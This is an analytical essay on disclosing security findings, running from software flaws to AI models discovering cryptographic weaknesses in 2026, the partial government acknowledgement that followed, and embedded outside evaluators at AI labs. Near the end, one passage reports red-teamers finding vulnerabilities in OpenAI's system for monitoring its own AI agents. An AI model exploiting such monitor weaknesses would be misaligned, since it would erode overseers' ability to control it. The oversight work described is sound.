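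Willis called the new notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", and argued that the existence of flaws should no longer alarm anyone, because every moderately complex system has some. This is a good reason to think the notices do little harm, since an attacker who is already sure that a phone contains flaws learns almost nothing from hearing that Google found one. An attacker would learn much more from the same notice about a cipher that experts had failed to break for 25 years. Project Zero's practice is therefore a good precedent for confirming routine findings but a weak one for surprising ones.

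Notices that are harmless individually can also give attackers a hint when read together. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 unfixed flaws still within their deadlines, 25 of them in Apple's code for decoding images. Anyone reading the list could see where Google's researchers were having success. The harm is probably small, since attackers have long known that such code is a good place to look, but intelligence agencies worry about this kind of mosaic inference.

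Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about early notices because they put pressure on vendors but could cause needless panic if they don't give a flaw's severity. Google also gains when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. One reader replied that half the flaws then on the list were in Google's own products. Google still lists its own flaws, and in November 2026 its Android or Pixel products accounted for five of the six whose deadlines had passed without a fix. Vendors resolved 54 of another 57 flaws on the list within 90 days, but the list can't show whether the notices made them any faster.

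Companies that receive reports of flaws may want more control over disclosure. In its terms for outsiders who look for flaws in its systems, Anthropic supports their right to publish eventually, but asks them not to disclose even the existence of a flaw until the company gives them written permission. Researchers who accept those terms let the company decide when the public learns of a problem, a power Project Zero does not give vendors.

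### When a government wants to keep the flaw

A government that finds a flaw may prefer to leave it unfixed, because its intelligence agencies can use it to get into foreign computers. But criminals or other countries may find the same flaw and use it against the government's citizens. US officials weigh these interests in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, where "equities" means different agencies' competing stakes.

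According to EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, a working group led by the Director of National Intelligence's office produced the government's policy on disclosing software flaws in 2008 and 2009 and placed the secretariat within the NSA. In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended that the government disclose every flaw unless it had a clear national security need to keep it secret. The Trump administration published the process's unclassified charter in November 2017.

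Under the U.S. government's charter, officials consider the risks of telling people about a flaw, the benefits of using it, and the options in between. For example, they can inform the vendor indirectly or give organisations a protective measure without revealing the flaw it protects against. A developer with good reason to hide a finding's existence could likewise recommend a precaution without saying what prompted it. However, if there is no obvious reason for the precaution, the recommendation is a clue that the finding exists.

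The government published the charter under pressure. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* recounts critics' allegations that attackers had exploited flaws the government had kept secret. The government had also lost control of some of its own hacking tools, which other people had used in attacks around the world, including the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017. Critics also object that the NSA, which has much to gain from keeping flaws secret, runs the secretariat.

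The stockpile may be smaller than many people imagine. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated from interviews, public documents and budget information that the NSA held only dozens of unreported flaws, according to Fortune (2016). This is only partly reassuring, because WannaCry spread through a single Windows flaw. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about another severe Windows flaw instead of exploiting it. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* acknowledged the praise this earned but warned against reading too much into it. One disclosure does not show how many flaws the agency kept.

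Developers therefore shouldn't treat a report to the government as a substitute for a report to the vendor. If a developer told only the NSA about a flaw in a popular browser, officials could decide to leave it open and use it. The charter also exempts flaws that the government holds under a nondisclosure agreement with a private partner, so such a flaw might not go through the usual review.

### Flaws that models find in other people's software

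Coordinated disclosure fits software flaws found by AI models well, because a flaw in a browser is the same whether a person or a model found it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy covers flaws its models find in other people's software. The company aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner.

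The number of findings makes the deadlines harder to apply. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling the company. But maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down that spring, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, a project that promotes good disclosure practice. A deadline puts pressure on a vendor that is stalling, but it does little to speed up a volunteer who already has fifty reports to read, and publishing on time may only expose the people who use the volunteer's software.

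Anthropic has had trouble meeting its own deadlines. Around June 2026, when it still allowed 90 days, the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed that limit without publication. Anthropic now also tries to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them. This is considerate, but no deadline applies to a flaw it hasn't yet reported. Outsiders can't tell how many unreported flaws there are or how long Anthropic has held them.

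AI models may not keep finding software flaws at the current rate. Melissa Hathaway, in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier's post *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), blames decades of careless programming for the flaws that models are now finding, and wants governments and industry to organise patching on a large scale. A reader of the post expected little of this work to remain once maintainers had fixed the old mistakes.

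Embargoes are also becoming harder to keep, since other people with similar models may find the same flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux flaw for which a researcher had negotiated a five-day embargo in the spring of 2026. Others had found the flaw independently, and they broke the embargo within hours. The 30-minute turnaround also weakens the case for waiting 30 days after a patch before publishing details, since an attacker with a good model may not need those details.

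The US government set up a clearinghouse for these findings, called Gold Eagle, under the executive order of June 2026. The Treasury and other agencies work with companies to check reported flaws, avoid duplicate searches and decide which flaws to fix first. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) announced that July that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports. Gold Eagle could spare maintainers a lot of repeated work. But Luta Security, a firm that advises on disclosure, objected that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate work only among its participants, and that people still do most of the checking and fixing.

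### Why a capability has no patch

Suppose a developer's unreleased model breaks into a water utility by using a flaw in one company's controller. The developer can report that flaw, and the company can patch it. But the model may also be able to find flaws in other controllers, and no vendor can patch that general ability.

| | Flaw in one product | Weakness in a widely used cipher | General ability of a model |
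|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The vendor and its customers | Standards bodies and everyone who uses the cipher | The developer, governments and anyone the model could harm |
| What they can do | Install a patch | Change to another cipher | Restrict the model and strengthen defences |
| When secrecy can end | After the patch or a deadline | When most users have changed over | No obvious point |

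The developer can train its model to refuse such requests, restrict who uses it and guard its weights, but these measures don't affect a rival's model that later reaches the same level. Utilities can strengthen their defences, but that work will never be finished, so there will be no day when the developer can safely publish everything. The developer would have to choose another end for the embargo, such as the model's release, the appearance of a similar ability in a publicly available model, or a set date.

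The deadline is also ineffective when a developer tests its own model. It puts pressure on a software vendor because somebody else found the flaw and can publish without permission. Here the same company finds the problem, is responsible for it and decides when to publish, so it can set a deadline and then extend it without telling anyone outside. An outside evaluator could apply that pressure, but only if its contract let it publish after a certain date whether or not the developer agreed.

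### Proposals for reporting capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, is the most detailed attempt to adapt the software rules to AI capabilities. A *dual-use capability* is one that people can use to cause harm or to prevent it. The paper proposes that whoever finds such a capability should report it to a coordinator, ideally in the US government. The finder might be the developer, a hired evaluator or an independent researcher. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to defenders, who would get as much time as possible to respond before the public finds out.

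In one of their examples, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which verifies the result, and the government and developers then use the same ability to strengthen the infrastructure. For a biological capability, officials might ask companies that make custom DNA to improve their screening. Defenders can therefore do a good deal about a capability that has no patch.

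O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders get this time only if attackers either don't yet know that the capability exists or have no access to a model that has it. The first condition supports refusing to confirm a finding. But the second is enough on its own, so while a model is unreleased and well guarded, the developer has much less reason to hide what it can do, apart from the risk of attracting thieves. Secrecy matters more when attackers could get the same capability from a model that is already available.

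In the interviews, many of the experts independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Developers that fear punishment for leaving something out might overwhelm the coordinator with reports, while others might say nothing because they aren't sure the legal protections for reporting would cover them.

Companies have made similar suggestions. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. The security company Rapid7 has called for AI developers to disclose capabilities in a standard form, and for the government to update the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

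The government has carried out only part of this. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped to build on a reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. President Trump's order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation instead. It lets developers give the government up to 30 days to examine their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners, with confidentiality rules protecting the company. Developers have also agreed to give models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models never released to the public.

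*Policy Pulse* was slightly unfair to complain that the order lets developers warn the government but doesn't address how the models' findings reach defenders. Officials can help choose the trusted partners who get early access, and the order also directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. But the order gives nobody the specific job of passing on a report that a model has a dangerous ability. Gold Eagle handles individual software flaws, and a water utility that isn't a trusted partner may not be told about a model that could find them.

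Governments also differ on how much to tell the public about models' capabilities. The US order keeps the measurement of models' cyber abilities classified, while the UK's AI Security Institute publicly reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks.

### The HAWK and AES results

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that Mythos had found, with full technical papers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the first was against HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to find schemes that resist quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years, but in about 60 hours Mythos found a way to roughly halve its effective key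 strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer.

The second result concerned AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best attack of its type on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical, because the target would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

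Anthropic handled its HAWK result much as a researcher handles a software flaw. It told the scheme's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and notified NIST's public mailing list when it published. It judged it safe to publish this attack and one on AES because neither affected any system in use. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the AES attack did not work on the full cipher. Publication also helped NIST, which runs its competition in public so that people can find weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme. If Anthropic had kept the HAWK result secret, NIST might have standardised a scheme weaker than its designers believed.

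The next day, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the HAWK result was "very meaningful" because the scheme had had a real chance of becoming a standard and now very likely would not. Doubling its key size would restore its strength but remove much of its efficiency advantage. He found the AES result much less interesting, a modest improvement on work from 2013 that might not save any time in practice. He also thought the timing was fortunate, since the world was already replacing its older public-key systems and could test the new ones before relying on them.

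Readers needed the full papers to make these distinctions, so for this finding, confirmation alone would have been more alarming than full disclosure. If Anthropic had confirmed only that its model had improved an attack on AES, many people would have feared for their bank accounts, and Green could not have told them how small the improvement was.

Openness also made the findings easier to check. Anyone can run the demonstration code for HAWK to see whether it works, but the AES attack can't be run, and two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that it was correct. Green warned that models are better at producing results that look real than real ones. A developer that keeps such a result secret has fewer people to catch mistakes and may be protecting an attack that doesn't work.

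Publication carried some risk, even though the attacks themselves were harmless. Anthropic released some of its researchers' instructions to the model and a record of the model's reasoning on AES, and estimated that each result had cost about $100,000. That gave other groups with strong models a template and evidence that the search was worth the money. Green noted that the HAWK attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. A hostile agency could try the same approach on schemes that people already use.

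Anthropic recognised that the next finding might be harder to publish, and asked what researchers should do if a model found weaknesses with an immediate effect on real systems. It also wrote that these two attacks were the strongest it had found so far. That statement reassured readers in July, but it risked becoming an accidental canary, because readers could have taken its absence from a later paper as a sign of a worse finding, such as those the company withheld in December.

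## What happened when AI models found weaknesses in internet encryption?

In 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption already in use. The companies told the US government and at first said nothing in public. On 2 December the government acknowledged that AI companies had found something, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged it themselves. Neither they nor the government has named an affected algorithm.

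### Private reports and paused research

Few details of the private period are public. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly reported them to the government. They chose not to publish exact dates, so outsiders can't check how quickly they reported the weaknesses.

The rest comes from unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report of 6 December, described private talks since the summer in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly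 because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all three had agreed.

A Reuters story of the same day, republished as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), was more definite. Its two sources said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. A week earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* had reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography.

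| Event | Date given | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Companies find weaknesses and report them to the government | "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI, on the record |
| Companies tell the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress | Since summer | Unnamed sources (VandeHei) |
| Anthropic pauses its cryptography research | October | One unnamed source (Geo News) |
| Google pauses its own | November | Two unnamed sources (Geo News) |
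| OpenAI tells researchers to stop | By 30 November | The Information |

These accounts broadly agree, but the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. At least one claim also became stronger when it was repeated. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian cites Reuters for the claim that the NSA has "shut down" the research, but Reuters wrote that the companies had paused it.

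On 28 July, Anthropic called its attacks on HAWK and AES the strongest it had found. If that was true, and the withheld finding is more serious, Anthropic made that finding after 28 July and kept it from the public for at most about four months.

The companies said nothing during this period, which worked for a while because hardly anyone knew to ask. Their silence also meant that banks, hospitals and software makers had no new reason to hurry.

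### A week of rumours

On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, published *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), a blog post about AI's recent proofs in mathematics and computer science. When readers asked about encryption in the comments, Aaronson answered. He later said he had simply refused to lie.

Two days later, in *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026), he used an imagined telephone call from a financial newsletter to distinguish his specific information from rumour. He had specific information that the AI companies would soon release a major theoretical result, which would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard endless rumours of results that would endanger systems in use. He had no specific information about those results, but took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about the companies' mathematics had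 often proved right.

Aaronson turned out to be right on both points, but many readers conflated them. By his account, hundreds of people on social media called him irresponsible or worse, and one demanded that his university fire him. Anthropic and OpenAI could have drawn the same distinction with more authority, but they were saying nothing.

Others tried to calm people without knowing much more. On 28 November, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote that it had seen no specific, actionable information about an immediate practical threat (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). This was honest but not very reassuring, since the people with such information were keeping it secret.

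That weekend Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 members come from universities, research institutes and industry, and serve in a personal capacity. CIRG advises on disclosing a break in a cipher, notifying those affected, and planning the cipher's replacement. Weis soon had to add that it was "not an Anthropic group" and that the post was neither an announcement nor a deliberate hint. Anthropic did not answer Otto's questions about the group or the rumours. When a company stays silent about a suspected finding, people may look for clues in anything its employees post.

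The group was useful in the following days, but it had no obvious power to settle the matter. It had not said how it would choose incidents or publish its conclusions, or whether it had any formal authority.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published the harmless result that Aaronson had described. Outsiders had already guessed the main paper's title by then. The published result concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which underlie several of the new post-quantum standards. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding are in encryption already in use and do not affect those standards.

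Anthropic had sent the work to several of the group's members on 16 November so they could publish an assessment the day it came out. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards with it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even they are far beyond practical reach.

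The result matters because enlarging each component of these schemes would increase their resistance to quantum attack much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But the standards keep the size of each component fixed and gain strength by adding more components. The group expected researchers to improve the attack soon, though perhaps not in ways that threaten real systems. It advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum encryption and to choose the strongest version each application could support.

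Other specialists agreed. Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new algorithms did not break lattice-based cryptography. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, judged that the algorithms only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two standards. Because Anthropic had published everything, outsiders could tell people how serious the results were within about a day.

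Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wondered why Anthropic had not released the paper as soon as the rumours started, since it posed no imminent threat. The question is fair because, although the reviewers needed some time, they had already had nine days when he wrote his first post. Releasing the paper then would have answered the speculation about lattices but not the rest, and it might have made Anthropic's silence about any other finding more conspicuous.

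### The government's partial acknowledgment

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not say which companies or which cryptography. They assessed that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

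The government gave a partial acknowledgment, admitting that findings existed but withholding what they were and who had made them. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the government's advice that day without saying whether they had made any of the findings.

The NSA, which had once refused to say whether it had exchanged messages with Google about a cyberattack, volunteered that AI companies had reported discoveries about encryption to it. Under the rule on official acknowledgment, it could then hardly refuse to say whether it had received any such reports, though it could probably still refuse to discuss a particular company or algorithm. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, called the warning "quite rare" in an interview with Paoletto for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

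The official statements were hard to reconcile, though they can all be true. In a separate release, the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, and described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat". It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today still endangers secrets that must be kept for years. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also allows for a threat that is immediate for only a few targets. But a hospital manager reading the two announcements might not know whether to call in the engineers that night.

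In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. The timing added to the confusion, because people heard on Monday that AI had found a flaw in the mathematics of the new standards, and on Wednesday the government told them to hurry towards those same standards. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) could not tell whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's lattice work. The best clues that they weren't were the NSA's mention of "companies" in the plural and its unchanged lattice-based recommendations.

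NIST, which sets the civilian standards, did not clear this up. According to Soghoian, it said in a statement on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it promised a faster timetable for retiring older ones. But it seemed to be discussing the published lattice research, not the private disclosures. It also did not link to the statement from its home page.

### Guessing the algorithms

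With no official answer, outsiders studied the NSA's guidance for clues. In it, the agency told operators to look for algorithms it did not approve for classified networks. The examples included most elliptic curves, which are the basis of a common type of public-key encryption and digital signature. The NSA exempted two larger curves, P-384 and P-521, but not P-256, which much of the internet uses. It did not single out RSA.

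Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that the discovery affected elliptic curves of about P-256's size. He also noticed that the NSA now accepted a combined method it had previously advised against, apparently because it was the quickest to deploy. Schneier (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. He later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographer's sense, meaning that it was weaker than expected, but not necessarily that anyone could read protected messages.

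The list of algorithms is weaker evidence than it seems. Matishak and Martin pointed out that the NSA did not call any of them broken, and that none was approved for these networks anyway, so the list might have looked much the same if no AI company had found anything. The change of mind about the combined method is better evidence, but it could just mean that the NSA was in a hurry. Schneier's source may have had inside knowledge, or may have been repeating a theory already circulating among cryptographers.

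People who appeared to have better information disagreed in public. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said the government or the companies had briefed Cloudflare, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Prince as saying that there were "things worse" than cracking RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency.

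If Valsorda was right, the government's refusal to name the algorithm did little to hide its identity from a capable attacker, who could read the same guidance. The refusal still protected the method, which matters more. If he was wrong, some engineers are prioritizing the wrong systems.

This kind of mosaic inference is hard to avoid when an agency has to tell people what to replace. The NSA could have revealed less by recommending that people replace all older public-key encryption, without listing examples, but operators with old equipment needed to know what they could safely use in the meantime. For them, the guidance suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

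### An acknowledgment without content

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged finding weaknesses in internet encryption but did not disclose their methods or which algorithms were affected. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

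The statement settled some questions that had caused much of the confusion. The companies said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards. They could have said this on 2 December without helping attackers, because the government had already admitted that the findings existed. They may have waited because they were consulting officials, but the delay left the public in avoidable doubt for three days.

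The companies did not make clear how serious the weaknesses were. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) called the disclosure "messy and confusing". It said the statement suggested that AI was not close to completely breaking any modern encryption, but noted that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings weakened the affected standards or cracked them completely.

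### What partial disclosure cost and gained

The government's announcement triggered what Geo News called a dramatic decline in the value of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography to prove who owns it. Some cryptocurrencies use methods on the NSA's list. Without knowing which algorithm was affected, sellers could not tell whether they were overreacting or being sensibly cautious. People speculated online that banks and large parts of the internet might be vulnerable within days or weeks.

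Soghoian worried more about how frightened organisations would react. Replacing encryption in a rush costs more than a planned replacement, and mistakes can take important systems offline. He compared a rushed replacement to the effort to fix the year 2000 computer bug, but without the years of planning and testing.

The announcements also led Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to speed up their moves to stronger encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and to finish critical systems sooner. By comparison, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. The government got companies to move this quickly without publishing anything that would let a reader repeat the attack.

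Restricting knowledge for months also gave the companies time to secure the work and the government time to prepare advice, while potential attackers had no official confirmation that the search was worthwhile. But it delayed defenders too. A hospital that needs a year to replace its encryption could finish by October 2027 if it heard about the danger on 2 October, but not until December 2027 if it heard on 2 December. With the later start, an adversary recording the hospital's traffic would collect two more months of patient records under the old encryption.

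That drawback has to be weighed against the help that an October announcement would have given attackers. Outsiders cannot estimate how much it would have helped them without knowing how hard the weaknesses are to find. VandeHei reported that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected, and that all three welcomed it. This suggests that neither the agency nor the companies thought silence could continue for long.

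### Who should decide?

The NSA wants more control over future findings, according to the two sources in Geo News. It was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI. It might also require companies to show it any significant code-breaking result first. The NSA had shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal rules or who would enforce them. The NSA did not respond to a request for comment.

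A first look resembles the voluntary system of 1981, though under that system academics could refuse the changes the NSA asked for. A clearance requirement would go much further, because it could exclude people from research. Reuters noted that the government had rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and that the requirement would be its strictest restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

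VandeHei argued that the NSA was the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis. He compared its scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He still considered the government's approach to encryption smart and proactive. If his account is right, the public may not know when a developer's silence about a delayed model reflects an official's decision.

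On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to claim the power to decide "who sees what when". He treated encryption as a special case, so his remarks do not imply that the government should control every dangerous finding.

Anthropic and OpenAI had consulted officials closely about disclosure, but in their joint statement they were less willing to accept limits on the research itself. They argued that testing models early gives defenders time to act. They also pointed out that American companies were not the only ones doing such work, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but it may still be right.

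The unnamed sources in Geo News offered some support for it. One said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Two months would be about two-thirds of that lead. But 90 days is a guess about general ability, and a rival might be much further behind in cryptography. Schneier expected OpenAI's internal restriction to help for only a few months, until openly available models caught up.

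Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. In an essay, he argued that independent cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to discuss them, and that NIST, rather than the NSA, should speak for the government. He understood that those who knew the details had been sworn to secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke publicly.

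Soghoian objects to the NSA mainly because, as critics of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process have long argued, the agency may gain when a weakness stays unfixed. But he acknowledged that the NSA had given the public more useful technical information than anyone else. NIST would be a more trusted source, but only if it said more than it did on 3 December.

*What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, focused on what people should do. It called the news "a big deal, but not the end of the world" because better algorithms were already available. It said that industry urgently needed to install them, and that users should keep their software up to date and use unique passwords. None of this advice depends on knowing which algorithm is weak, which is a good reason to acknowledge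 a finding early even if the details must wait.

CIRG wanted AI developers to tell cryptographers more about what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Defenders would then know which replacements to trust. But publishing a list of the systems that survived would also help attackers find the ones that didn't, so developers might have to share it privately at first. CIRG reviewed the lattice work in two weeks under an informal arrangement, which suggests that outside experts can examine a sensitive result before publication without the NSA deciding who may take part.

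### What outsiders cannot yet judge

The most important unknown is how much faster the weaknesses make an attack. A cipher that would take a billion years to break instead of a trillion is weaker but still safe to use, while one that would take a month in a large data centre is not. The companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat fits the first case better, and the hurry to replace encryption fits the second, but neither is enough to rule out the other case.

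Outsiders can't tell whether the months of silence prevented an attack. Someone who records encrypted traffic and decrypts it later may leave no trace on the victim's computers, so the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that none occurred. They also don't know whether another government already had the same result. The NSA may have had it too, and only people with access to its secrets can say whether the AI companies told it anything new.

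If the companies eventually publish the findings and their dates, cryptographers will be able to work out how hard the weaknesses were to find and whether the guesses about P-256 were right. They could also compare the dates of each private report and the public warning to judge whether defenders waited longer than necessary.

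## How can outsiders check a finding that stays secret?

Until Anthropic and OpenAI publish their cryptography findings, the public has to take their word for how serious the weaknesses are and when the companies found them. A developer can keep a finding secret without requiring this much trust. It can show the evidence to outside evaluators or government testers, publish a cryptographic hash that can later show what it knew on a given date, or sometimes prove a claim mathematically. Its employees can also report to outsiders without its permission.

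### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator with standing access inside an AI company. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a team from METR this access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment, desks, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

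METR had already been working at Anthropic since August to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

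METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report and had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that it had removed confidential details that could help its competitors progress faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any conclusion depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers learn much more from these disclosures than they would from "we neither confirm nor deny."

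An assessor who sees both versions of a document can also catch a public statement that is more confident than the private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

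An assessor's right to disclose redactions makes it harder for a company to hide that a finding exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed four companies, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. If METR regularly includes that statement, readers can take its omission as a sign that something important was redacted, as with a warrant canary. An assessor can limit what the omission reveals by covering many subjects in one report, so that readers can't tell which one the hidden material concerns.

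In November 2026, OpenAI made agreements with four embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying models' behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

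The scope of an assessment matters because an assessor can vouch only for what it was assigned to examine. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had discovered new vulnerabilities. They would have had no particular reason to find a weakness in a cipher. A delay can also hide more than a redaction, because readers won't notice that a report is missing if they didn't know to expect it. A developer could prevent this by announcing in advance when each report is due.

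These terms are still better than most evaluators had in 2025. That year, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's evaluators needed the company's approval to publish results from pre-release tests. Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers, and its own staff wrote up the testers' results.

### Can the public trust the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it was too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it had granted. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. In financial auditing, such ties might require an accountant to decline the work.

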